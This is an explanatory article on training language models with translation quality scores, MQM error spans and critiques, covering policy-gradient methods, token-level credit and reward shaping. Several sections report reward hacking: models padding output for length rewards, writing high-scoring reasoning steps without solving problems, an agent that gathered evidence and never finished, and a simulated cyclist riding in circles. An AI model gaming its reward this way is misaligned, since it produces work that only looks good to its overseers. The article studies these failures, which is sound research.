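# Error spans and quality scores as training signals for language models

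## What are quality scores, error spans and critiques?

Developers improve language models partly by judging the models' outputs and feeding the judgements back into training or a prompt. A judgement can be a quality score, which is one number for a whole output. It can be a set of error spans, which are stretches of the output that an annotator has marked as wrong, usually with the type and severity of each error. Or it can be a critique, which explains in prose what is wrong, why, and sometimes how to fix it. People or other models can supply any of these.

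Most experiments comparing these signals come from machine translation. Researchers have held a public evaluation since 2006 at WMT, a yearly workshop that later became a conference. The WMT archives contain both scores and error spans from human annotators.

### One translation, three judgements

In an example from the survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a system translates the Portuguese sentence "A melhor comida do mundo é a portuguesa" ("The best food in the world is Portuguese") as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese."

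The simplest way to judge this translation is direct assessment, WMT's official method from 2017. A rater compares the translation with its source and picks a number from 0 to 100. The survey's example score of 0.7 out of 1 is equivalent to 70 on this scale. Verbal anchors on the scale help raters a little. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) describes 33 as "some meaning preserved" and 66 as most of the meaning with few grammar mistakes. Six of the eight words here are right, so 70 is defensible. But the translation reverses what the author meant, so 20 would be at least as defensible. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell whether the rater gave more weight to the correct words or to the reversed meaning.

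Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an annotator highlights the wrong words and labels them:

- "worst" (characters 4 to 9): accuracy error, major
- "are" (characters 28 to 31): fluency error, minor

A critique of the same sentence could read: "'Melhor' means 'best', so 'worst' turns a compliment into an insult. 'Are' should be 'is', because 'food' is singular." It covers the same two errors but adds a reason and a correction for each. *The Devil is in the Errors* (Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) briefly describes InstructScore, an evaluator that produces this kind of explanation along with each error it marks.

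The two errors also differ in kind, since one affects faithfulness and the other fluency. Faithfulness is agreement with the source or with the facts, and translation researchers call it adequacy or accuracy. Fluency is how natural and well formed the text is, whether or not it is right. Correcting only the grammar would give "The worst food in the world is Portuguese", which is fluent but still unfaithful.

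### How MQM turns spans into a number

MQM is a general catalogue of translation errors that grew out of two European Union projects, and users can prune or extend it. WMT's version comes from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), in which professional translators annotated output from the 2020 contest. Its main categories are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and locale convention (such as date and currency formats). A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, while a minor error is noticeable but doesn't obscure the meaning. Annotators can also log a neutral remark, which carries no penalty. They mark at most five errors per segment (the sentence or short passage being judged), choosing the worst if there are more. If a segment is too garbled to pick out separate errors, they mark all of it as a single "non-translation".

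The score is a weighted count:

$$\text{MQM} = 25\,n_{\text{non-translation}} + 5\,n_{\text{major}} + 1\,n_{\text{minor}} + 0.1\,n_{\text{minor punctuation}}$$

For the Portuguese example this gives 5 + 1 = 6. The score is a penalty, with 0 being perfect and 25 the worst possible, and many papers flip its sign and write −6. Major punctuation errors keep the full weight of 5 because a comma can change the meaning of a sentence, as it does in "Let's eat, grandma".

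Freitag and colleagues fixed the weight of minor errors at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for major ones. They chose 5 because it best combined stable rankings of translation systems with the ability to tell the systems apart. Some training methods have since used these weights to set how strongly a model is penalized for each error, although the weights were chosen to compare competing systems, not to train them.

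The error spans can't be recovered from the score. If one annotator's score is 6, the five-error limit means the segment must have one major error and one ordinary minor error, but the score doesn't show which words were wrong or how. "The best food in the world is the Chinese" would plausibly also score 6, for errors in different words. Other scores don't even determine the severities. A 5 can mean one major error or five minor ones, and a 25 can mean five major errors or complete gibberish. The study also averaged the scores of three annotators per segment, so a published 6 might come from a 5, a 6 and a 7. Scores don't reflect span length either, since a wrong word and a wrong clause count the same.

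The spans don't fix one number either, because the formula is a choice. The general MQM standard recommends 10 for a major error where WMT uses 5. Geng, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Unify word-level and span-level tasks*, use a variant that divides the penalty by the number of words and subtracts the result from 1. For one of its 2026 evaluation tasks, WMT26 (2026) starts from 100 and takes off 10 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one. Here is the same pair of errors under all four:

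| Formula | Working | Result | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT weights | 5 + 1 | 6 | 0 |
| General MQM standard | 10 + 1 | 11 | 0 |
| Length-normalised, as in Geng and colleagues | 1 − 6/8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| WMT26 conversion | 100 − 10 − 2.5 | 87.5 | 100 |

A reader who saw 0.25 and 87.5 side by side would hardly guess that they describe one sentence.

Error spans can also miss part of an error. Geng and colleagues reproduce a WMT example in which the German translation of an English headline about a government that "retires" tax officials uses the verb "zieht … zurück" ("withdraws"). The two parts of the German verb are at opposite ends of the sentence. The annotator marked "zieht" as a major error but left "zurück" unmarked, so the word-by-word labels count half of the wrong verb as correct. Omissions are hard to mark because the missing phrase isn't in the translation, so WMT's MQM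 guidelines let annotators mark the source text instead.

The 2020 English–German results help explain why translation researchers took the trouble to annotate errors. WMT's own raters, who gave direct scores, had ranked one of three human translations last among ten entries. With MQM it ranked third, behind the other two human translations. A separate group of professional translators also put the three human translations on top using plain ratings from 0 to 6, so much of the difference came from the raters' expertise and not from the MQM format.

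### Error Span Annotation

MQM needs trained experts, and labelling every error by type takes time. In 2024, WMT's general translation task adopted a simpler scheme, Error Span Annotation (ESA). Annotators mark error spans as major or minor without labelling their type, then score the whole segment from 0 to 100 with their marks still visible. Kocmi and colleagues, who designed ESA, found it faster and cheaper than MQM.

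In ESA, the annotator both marks the error spans and chooses the score, so the score can hold information that the spans lack. One item in the annotators' tutorial, for example, has them mark no errors in a translation that is merely unnatural but set the slider to about 70. In the English–German test by Kocmi and colleagues, the direct scores also matched an independent MQM ranking of systems better than scores computed from the same annotators' spans did. The WMT weights still seem fairly sensible, because when the researchers searched for the weighting that best matched the annotators' direct scores, they found 4.8 for a major error and 1 for a minor one.

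At the 2025 contest, annotators used ESA for every language pair with human evaluation except two, which kept MQM (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). For 2026, WMT moved to a contrastive version by Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026, *Contrastive ESA*), in which annotators see several translations of a document side by side. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) treats both MQM and ESA as the de facto gold standards at WMT.

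The change makes the data less useful for training. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 error spans over 48 systems in the 2026 release, and the field for error type is empty for all of them. Developers can still weight the errors by severity, but they would need another round of labelling to separate unfaithful translations from clumsy ones.

### How a model learns from feedback

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the output, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to token $y_t$, given $x$ and the tokens before it. Every method below adjusts $\theta$ to make good outputs more probable, but the methods require different information about which outputs are good.

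Supervised fine-tuning needs outputs worth copying. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

which raises the probability of every token in the example. Fine-tune on the flawed translation above and "worst" becomes more likely along with everything else. Feedback therefore enters as a filter: score the outputs, throw away the bad ones, train on the rest. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, use this as one of their baselines, keeping only human translations and machine translations with no marked errors.

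Preference learning needs a comparison. Its best-known form is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which takes two outputs for the same input, a better one $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

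Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets how strongly the loss ties the model to the frozen copy. The loss trains the model to favour the better output over the worse one by more than it did at the start. Quality scores are easy to convert into such pairs. Zhang and colleagues pair up all translations of a source sentence whose MQM scores differ, and they have about ten translations per source, which can give 45 pairs. The conversion discards the size of the gap, so a flawless translation and gibberish form the same kind of pair as two translations that score 1 and 1.1.

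Reinforcement learning has the model write new outputs during training and rewards the good ones. People can't grade millions of outputs on demand, so developers usually first train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people or experts would judge an output. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) gives the usual sequence as supervised fine-tuning, then reward-model training, then reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO maximises

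$$J_{\text{PPO}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\right)\right]$$

The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the outcome was after token $t$ than expected from the model's past results. The ratio $\rho_t$ compares the token's probability under the current weights with its probability when the model generated the output. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. Clipping removes the incentive to change any probability much in a single update. To estimate the advantage, PPO needs another network, a value model, which predicts the reward still to come.

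Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the value model. It samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same input, collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and grades each output against the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of its rewards.

Suppose the model produces four translations of the Portuguese sentence, and the reward for each is its negated MQM score. The flawed translation gets −6, and the others get −5, −1 and 0. The mean is −3 and the standard deviation is about 2.55, so the flawed translation has an advantage of about −1.18 and the perfect one has an advantage of about +1.18.

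Standard GRPO then applies that −1.18 to every token of the flawed translation. "Food in the world" is penalised as much as "worst", though nothing is wrong with it. The problem of working out which parts of an output earned or lost the reward is called credit assignment. With enough samples the noise partly averages out, because "food" also appears in good translations. PPO's value model can distinguish between tokens, but if the only reward is one number at the end, it has to learn those distinctions from that number. Error spans are more direct because they can supply token-level rewards: −5 at "worst", −1 at "are" and 0 everywhere else.

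Another danger of a learned reward is over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while true quality falls. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and enough training pushes the generator towards outputs that the model wrongly scores highly. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, which delays the problem. The WMT25 findings include a result consistent with over-optimisation. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human annotators placed it considerably below the best systems. These rankings show that automatic and human judgements can differ widely, but they do not establish that over-optimisation was the cause.

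### Where the feedback goes

The same set of marked errors can be used in quite different ways, so papers on "using MQM data" are easy to misread.

One use of these signals is to train the generator, the model that writes the text. All the losses and rewards in the previous section change its weights. Zhang and colleagues train a generator directly on error spans, and they present their method as the first to fine-tune a translation model on span-level MQM data.

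Earlier work mostly used the annotations to train judges, which are models that evaluate text but don't translate it. Google's *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) presents two judges. MetricX is trained on direct-assessment and MQM scores to predict a score, and GemSpanEval is trained on MQM spans to find error spans. In *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026) had GPT-4o mark errors in about 31,000 segments and trained COMET, a scoring model, on the result. That experiment did not improve any translation system. A judge improves a generator only when someone uses it for that purpose, for instance as the reward model in reinforcement learning or as a filter for fine-tuning data.

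Finally, a developer can put the feedback in a prompt, showing a model its own draft with the score, the marked errors or the critique and asking for a revision. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the model may repeat the same mistake on another text. Prompting for a revision also differs from prompting for a judgement, as AutoMQM, the method of Fernandes and colleagues, does. Its prompt contains worked examples of marked errors, and the model marks the errors in a new translation without correcting them.

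Some projects combine these types of feedback. *Bridging the Gap* describes work by Scheurer and colleagues, who collected written feedback on a model's summaries and prompted a model to revise the summaries using that feedback. They then fine-tuned a model on the revisions, so the critiques affected the weights only through the revised summaries.

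## What can a model learn from a marked error that a score cannot teach?

Suppose a sentence in a medical leaflet means "The patient should take two tablets with food every morning", and a model produces two flawed translations of it:

- A: "The patient should take ten drops with food every morning"
- B: "The pacient should takes two tablet with foods every mornings"

Translations A and B each have ten words, and for simplicity each word counts as one token. An annotator would mark "ten drops" in A as a major error and five single words in B as minor errors. Under the WMT weights, both translations lose 5 points. A developer with only the scores would treat them as equally bad, even though A gives the wrong dose and B has only minor errors.

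Marked errors can carry much more information than a score computed from them. If an annotator marks at most five errors in a ten-token output, and each error covers one token and is either minor (1 point) or major (5 points), there are 12,585 possible markings but only 20 possible scores. A score of 5 could come from any of 262 markings, ten with one major error and 252 with five minor ones. The marks therefore carry at most 13.6 bits and the score at most 4.3. Real annotations carry less, because some patterns of error are much more common than others and annotators disagree. Error types and longer spans would raise the figure for the marks.

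### One advantage for the whole output, or one for each token

Reinforcement learning moves a model's weights along the policy gradient, the direction in which the expected reward $J$ rises fastest. When each output has a single score $R(x,y)$, the formula, adapted from Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot \big(R(x,y) - b\big)\right]$$

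Here $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward of the group. Each gradient term is the change in the weights that would make one token more likely, and the same number multiplies every term. If the group's average reward is −3, all twenty tokens in the two translations get −2, although thirteen of them have nothing wrong with them.

With a separate reward $r_t$ for each token, the multiplier can differ from token to token:

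$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot \Big(\sum_{k \ge t} r_k - b_t\Big)\right]$$

Each token now answers only for rewards from its own position onwards. If the token rewards add up to the score, the two formulas agree on average, so with unlimited samples they would train the model identically. That is because the choice of a token can't affect rewards that the output has already collected. Averaged over all possible next tokens $v$, the gradient term is zero:

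$$\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v) = \nabla_\theta \sum_v \pi_\theta(v) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Multiplying it by a number fixed before the choice therefore adds only noise that averages to zero. The token-level formula leaves that noise out.

Suppose the rewards of the ten tokens vary independently, each with variance $\sigma^2$. The shared score then has variance $10\sigma^2$. The variance of the sum from a token onwards falls from $10\sigma^2$ at the first token to $\sigma^2$ at the last and averages $5.5\sigma^2$, so using this sum instead of the shared score roughly halves the noise. One objective in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each token's gradient by that token's reward alone. The variance is then $\sigma^2$ for every token, and one sample gives as steady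 a signal as ten samples with a shared score. However, this introduces bias, because a word that is harmless in itself but forces an error later in the sentence is not penalized for that error.

For the two translations, the token rewards look like this, with A's 5-point penalty split evenly over its two wrong words:

| Position | A | Own reward | Sum from here on | B | Own reward | Sum from here on |
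|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | 0 | −5 | The | 0 | −5 |
| 2 | patient | 0 | −5 | pacient | −1 | −5 |
| 3 | should | 0 | −5 | should | 0 | −4 |
| 4 | take | 0 | −5 | takes | −1 | −4 |
| 5 | ten | −2.5 | −5 | two | 0 | −3 |
| 6 | drops | −2.5 | −2.5 | tablet | −1 | −3 |
| 7 | with | 0 | 0 | with | 0 | −2 |
| 8 | food | 0 | 0 | foods | −1 | −2 |
| 9 | every | 0 | 0 | every | 0 | −1 |
| 10 | morning | 0 | 0 | mornings | −1 | −1 |

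The own-reward columns are about as clear as feedback of this kind gets. The sums are less clear because in A they give no penalty to "with food every morning" but still give the full 5-point penalty to "The patient should take". PPO's value model can remove most of this misplaced penalty. If it predicts a further loss of 2 points both before and after "should", the word has not changed the expected loss, so its advantage is close to zero.

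All of this depends on accurately placed marks. In the headline about tax officials, only half of the German verb is marked, so token-level training would penalise "zieht" and leave "zurück" untouched. A shared score would at least have penalised both.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, formally analyze how many samples a learner needs when it has a fixed set of past outputs, each consisting of $H$ decisions. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable reward, a learner given only the total reward for each output needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ outputs. With a reward for every decision, the lower bound is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. They attribute the extra factor of $H$ purely to compressing the rewards into one number, since their hard case is a simple chain with two choices at each step and no randomness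 in what follows each choice.

Learning from pass-or-fail scores can take far more outputs than learning from scores summed over decisions. If an output earns 1 when all $H$ of its decisions are right and 0 otherwise, Ren and Xie prove that a learner may need on the order of $2^H$ outputs, which is about a thousand for ten decisions and a billion for thirty. An MQM score resembles the summed kind because it adds up penalties, but a label that records only whether a translation is error-free resembles the pass-or-fail kind.

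An earlier paper, *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025), proved that learning from totals is no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in $H$. Its method looks for step rewards whose sums match the observed totals, then trains on those. This is compatible with the result above, because a factor of $H$ is polynomial. Whether that factor is small enough in practice depends on the annotation budget, since for thirty decisions it could mean roughly thirty times as many scored outputs. Both proofs assume that the past outputs cover the good choices reasonably well, and neither accounts for a language model writing new outputs during training. The noise argument does have some practical support. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), toxicity fell in fewer training steps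 with a reward after each sentence than with one at the end.

### What the marks leave out

If a translation leaves out "with food" but is otherwise perfect, every word in it is still right. WMT lets annotators mark the omission in the source, but a mark there doesn't assign a reward to any output token. Wu and colleagues had the same problem with answers to questions. Their annotators could record missing information only as an error in the whole answer, though they also marked the sentences in the reference passages that the answer should have used. The team turned these records into comparisons between answers and used them to train a reward model that gives one completeness score at the end of each answer. Such a score can penalise an omission but doesn't identify what is missing, which a critique can do.

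Structural faults are similar, because they lie in the relation between passages. If a leaflet puts the warning after the dose it applies to, neither sentence is wrong on its own. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, found a similar problem while training a model to write web applications. When a button does nothing, the cause may be in the button, the code that handles the click or a variable somewhere else. Their system starts from the code that a diagnosing model identifies as the cause and widens the mark to related functions and variables, which catches more of the possible causes but also covers more correct code. A score would count the failure without locating it, whereas a critique could describe the relation directly ("move the warning above the dose").

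Marks alone also don't determine which of two flawed outputs is better. Someone has to choose weights first, and A and B tie under the WMT weights. A rater who scored the translations directly, or compared them, would presumably prefer B. But overall judgements are hard to learn from. The reward model that Wu and colleagues trained on overall preferences agreed with the human choice in only 57.2% of comparisons, barely better than chance. Their completeness model, trained on a narrower question, reached 70.9%.

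Jin and colleagues use the score to set the direction of the update and the marks to set its strength. In an output with a negative advantage, they multiply the update by 3 for tokens directly implicated in a fault, by 1.5 for related code and by 1 for everything else. With an advantage of −2, "ten" in translation A would get −6 and "patient" −2. If the rest of the group is even worse and the group's average is −9, A has an advantage of +4, and tripling the update on "ten drops" would reinforce the wrong dose. So in outputs with a positive advantage, they leave marked tokens at 1 and multiply unmarked ones by 1.2. "Patient" then gets +4.8 and "ten" gets +4, so the wrong dose still becomes more likely, though by less than the words around it. Separate token rewards could make "ten" less likely even in the best output of a poor group.

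Error spans also don't record praise. Leaving a word unmarked means only that it isn't wrong, so a routine rendering and a brilliant translation of a pun both get a reward of 0. A score can be higher for the brilliant translation, and a critique can identify the phrase that makes it better.

Finally, marking "ten" as an error doesn't give the model the correct word, "two". Suppose the model gave "ten" a probability of 60%, "three" 30% and "two" 10%. A policy-gradient step that lowers the probability of "ten" raises the alternatives, but it raises "three" more than "two" because "three" was already more likely. The model can still learn "two" if it samples that word during training and receives no penalty, but this may take many attempts. A score doesn't supply the correct word either. A critique can include it, though a developer must still find a way to train the correction into the model's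 weights.

Feedback in words can also provide a token-level signal without anyone marking positions. Shen and colleagues describe methods that run the model over its own output twice, once with the feedback in the prompt and once without, and reward each token according to how much more probable the feedback makes it. The feedback in their experiments included test results, error messages and correct answers, but not reviewers' prose. In a coding example, the plain version of this reward favoured stock phrases such as "To solve this problem efficiently" about as much as the choice of algorithm, so the researchers added a correction that subtracts the part of the reward that a token would earn whatever the problem.

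### How token rewards can change the goal

The token rewards in the table above add up to the original score, so they don't change the ranking of outputs. Many practical schemes lack this property. Ramos and colleagues, for example, give every token in a span the full weight for its severity. With the MQM values, the penalty for "ten drops" is then 10 points instead of 5, and A ranks below B. That ranking is sensible here, but it results from the length of the span. Under the same rule, the penalty for a wrong word is four times as large if the tokenizer splits it into four tokens.

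Positive rewards have a larger effect. Ramos and colleagues also designed their own severity map, which gives 8 to a correct token, 4 to a minor error, 2 to a major one and 1 to a critical one. (The section on rewards covers how well it trains a translation model.) If the rewards are summed, translation A earns 8 × 8 + 2 × 2 = 68 and translation B earns 5 × 8 + 5 × 4 = 60, so the translation with the wrong dose now scores higher. Every value in the map is positive, so any extra token also raises the total. A perfect ten-word translation earns 80, but "The patient should take two tablets together with some food every single morning" has thirteen words and earns 104 if the annotator finds no errors, or 92 if the annotator marks the three added words as minor errors.

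Dividing by length only partly helps. The perfect translation then gets 8 at any length, but adding three correct filler words to A would raise it from 6.8 to about 7.1 by diluting its error. Maps with no positive values have the opposite bias. With the MQM values, an empty translation gets 0, the same as a perfect one, unless something else penalises the omission.

Ramos and colleagues write that PPO's clipping helps keep longer outputs from accumulating disproportionate rewards. Clipping may slow the drift towards longer text, but it doesn't change which output has the highest total reward.

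The question-answering system of Wu and colleagues gives +1 to each sentence that its factuality model passes and −1 to each that fails, and it scores the relevance of each clause the same way. After training, about 83% of sentences passed on factuality, so an extra sentence earned about +0.65 on average before weighting. Only 52% of clauses passed on relevance, so an extra clause earned about +0.03. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, average answer length rose from 102 to 179, and the model copied large parts of the reference passages. Summing the sentence rewards may not be the only cause of the longer answers, because the completeness reward was still active and also favours length.

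Rewards for individual steps of reasoning can go wrong in a related way. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems and found that summing the step rewards taught them to write high-scoring "thinking" steps without solving the problem. They replaced the sum with the minimum, so that a solution's value is that of its worst step. Applied to the translations with MQM penalties, this rule gives A −5 and B −1, and adding correct padding doesn't raise the score. It would also treat five minor errors as no worse than one. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent's step rewards kept rising late in training while its reward for the final result fell, because it kept gathering evidence and often never finished. Fading out the step rewards largely fixed this, but the agent then did only about as well as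 one trained on the final result alone (0.568 against 0.559).

Reinforcement-learning researchers knew of this kind of problem long before language models. In the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes an account of a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles because it was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalized for riding away.

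Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, established when added rewards are safe. Let $F(s,a,s')$ be an extra reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$. Suppose there is a function $\Phi$, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state so that

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. Then every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. If there is no discounting, the potential of the end state must be zero. The condition is also necessary in the sense that, without further knowledge of the task, no other form of added reward carries the guarantee. For the cyclist, it would mean paying back on the way out whatever the ride in had earned.

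In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. With $\gamma = 1$, the added rewards over an output of $T$ tokens cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})\big) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The rest depends only on the prompt, so every possible output for that prompt gains or loses the same amount and their ranking doesn't change.

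Severity rewards generally don't meet the theorem's requirement that the potential be zero at the end state. A prefix contains its own history, so one can define $\Phi$ as the sum of the token rewards so far, which makes each reward a difference of potentials. But the potential of a finished output would then be its total severity reward, which is 68 for A, 60 for B and 80 for the perfect translation under the map of Ramos and colleagues. Another complication is that error annotators judge finished text, so the reward for one word can depend on later words.

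A developer could satisfy the condition by subtracting the total again at the last token. For A, the developer would add −2.5 at "ten", −2.5 at "drops" and +5 at the end, where the model also receives its score of −5. The +5 and −5 cancel, leaving the token rewards in the table. Moving a score's penalties to the words that caused them is therefore safe, provided they still add up to the score.

Wu and colleagues compute a toxicity reward after each sentence. They measure the toxicity of the text so far and reward the drop since the previous sentence. If toxicity goes from 0 to 0.1, then 0.6, then 0.5, the rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1. They add up to −0.5, the same penalty the finished text would have received if it were scored only at the end.

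The theorem guarantees that safe shaping preserves the goal set by the original score, including any mistakes in it. If the score rates a wrong dose and five spelling and grammar errors as equally bad, they remain equally bad after shaping. A developer who wants the dose to matter more has to change the goal by choosing different severity weights, then check how those weights affect length.

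## Who marks the errors, and how accurate are the marks?

A token-level reward penalises particular words, so misplaced marks can lead to penalties on correct words. Professional translators, less specialised raters and language models all produce marks for training, and even the professionals often disagree about where the errors are.

### Agreement among people

*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) compared error marks from professional translators who regularly do MQM annotation, eight for Chinese–English and ten for English–German. Three of them independently marked each news translation. The paper measures agreement between two raters with character-level F1, treating one rater's marks as the reference. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the other rater's marked characters that the reference also marks, and recall, the share of the reference's marked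 characters that the other rater also marks. Characters that both raters marked but with different severities get half credit. Pairs of raters scored between 0.31 and 0.35, where identical marks would score 1.

The researchers also checked how often two raters' MQM scores ranked two translations of the same source the same way (first better, second better or a tie). The rankings matched in 53% to 58% of cases, compared with about 33% for random guessing. This percentage can't be compared directly with the F1 because they are on different scales. But scores can agree when spans don't, because errors in different words can add up to the same penalty.

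In Wu and colleagues' question-answering study, annotators likewise seldom agreed on the exact boundaries of an error, but they agreed more often on whether a sentence contained one. This favours rewards for whole sentences, like the study's factuality reward, over rewards for single words.

Riley and colleagues then had raters review a finished set of marks without telling them whether the marks were their own, a colleague's or a machine's. Raters deleted about 10% of their own earlier marks and added new ones equal to 30% to 41% of the original number. With a colleague's marks, they deleted 21% to 25% and added 55% to 59%. Most of the changes therefore added errors that the first pass had missed. The review also increased agreement between separate raters. For English–German, agreement rose from 0.32 to 0.39 on spans and from 57% to 66% on scores.

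To test whether reviewers trust whatever is already marked, the researchers planted false errors in one document per language pair. They labelled one or two tokens as a major error where none of the three original raters had marked anything. Reviewers left 13% of the false errors unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. A few careless reviewers raised these averages. The median reviewer kept 9% and 13.5% respectively, while one kept 79%. Human review therefore removes most false marks, but how many remain depends heavily on the reviewer.

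### Time and cost

Marking spans needn't take longer than giving an overall judgement. Wu and colleagues report that annotators took about six minutes per item to give either span feedback or a preference between answers. In translation, the time depends mostly on how thorough the annotators are. When Yandex researchers collected marks on English–Russian translations for *Beyond Prompts*, expert translators took a median of 14 minutes per segment, and raters without translation training took 5. WMT's annotators, using ESA, spent about 68 seconds per segment on the same language pair in 2025.

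The faster marks were mostly right but very incomplete. Judged against the experts, the WMT annotators had a precision of 62% and a recall of 12%. Similarly, in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2025), expert annotators covered 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had marked, but WMT's annotators covered only 21% of those the experts had marked. A developer who trains on such data can mostly trust the marks, but can't assume that an unmarked word is correct.

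Even experts disagree about severity. The Yandex team used a five-point severity scale and checked one expert against two others. Of the errors that the other two rated 4 or 5, the expert marked 65% but rated only 54% at 3 or higher. About a tenth of these serious errors would therefore have received a small penalty under a severity map.

The team estimates that one expert pass over 10,000 segments costs about $48,920, and one pass by less specialised raters costs $6,500. A single language model costs between $20 and $385 for the same job. Few developers can pay for several human opinions on each translation at these prices. According to *In the Blind*, only 19.2% of the translations in the 2026 WMT release, counting each system's version of a segment separately, have more than one annotation pass, so the rest have no second set of marks to compare or average.

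### How automatic annotators work

xCOMET, by Guerreiro and colleagues (2024), is a neural network trained on human annotations. It reads the source and the translation, plus a reference translation if there is one, and labels each token as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. Neighbouring tokens with error labels form a span. The same network also predicts a quality score, so developers can use it for either kind of reward. It doesn't give an error type or an explanation.

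GEMBA-MQM, by Kocmi and Federmann (2023), is a prompt for GPT-4 containing MQM instructions and three worked examples. The model replies with a list of errors, each with its type and severity. Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?*, apply the same method to newer models and compute the score from the list with fixed weights like WMT's. The score therefore adds no information beyond the error list, whereas xCOMET predicts a score directly.

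Fernandes and colleagues' AutoMQM method produces the same kind of list. It began as a prompt for Google's PaLM models, but Riley and colleagues used a version of Gemini 1.0 Pro fine-tuned on WMT's MQM data from 2020 to 2022.

Language models are better at quoting a wrong word than at giving its position. When Wang and colleagues asked three models for both, the positions were inconsistent, so the team searched for the quoted words and took the match closest to the stated position. If a sentence contains "the" four times and only one is wrong, a bad match penalizes a correct word.

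The number of marks also varies widely. Riley and colleagues found that people marked 2.7 times as many errors as GEMBA-MQM and AutoMQM did. Wang and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-4o, which marked 3.29 errors per segment where people marked 1.59. They asked GPT-4o to rate the severity of each error from 1 to 5 and discarded those rated 1 or 2, which removed nearly half of the marks and slightly improved agreement with people, from an F1 of 0.333 to 0.347. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric-as-Experts* that giving the Qwen3 models a longer list of MQM error types helped them catch more errors but also produced more false marks. Zhan and colleagues found that reasoning models marked errors even in translations that people considered error-free.

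### Early accuracy figures

The first measurements showed low accuracy. Zhang and colleagues prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to mark errors and measured a character-level F1 of 19.14 out of 100, with a precision of 14.34 and a recall of 28.76. *Guiding Large Language Models to Post-Edit Machine Translation with Error Annotations* (Ki and Carpuat, 2024) found that automatic spans matched human ones in only 24 to 42 of 200 cases.

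These figures look less bad next to the 31 to 35 out of 100 that professional translators reached with each other, although on different data. Precision can also be low because human annotators miss real errors, and an automatic mark on a missed error counts as false. Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, report that automatic annotators at WMT25 averaged 21.6% precision against MQM marks but only 10.2% against the sparser ESA marks. The two sets cover different languages, which may explain part of the gap.

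Wang and colleagues looked at a sample of GPT-4o's extra marks and found that many were justified. One Chinese source sentence meant that a battery was in use, but the translation was "The battery is working." GPT-4o marked "working" as a major error, and the researchers agreed that the meaning was wrong.

### How the matching rule changes the ranking

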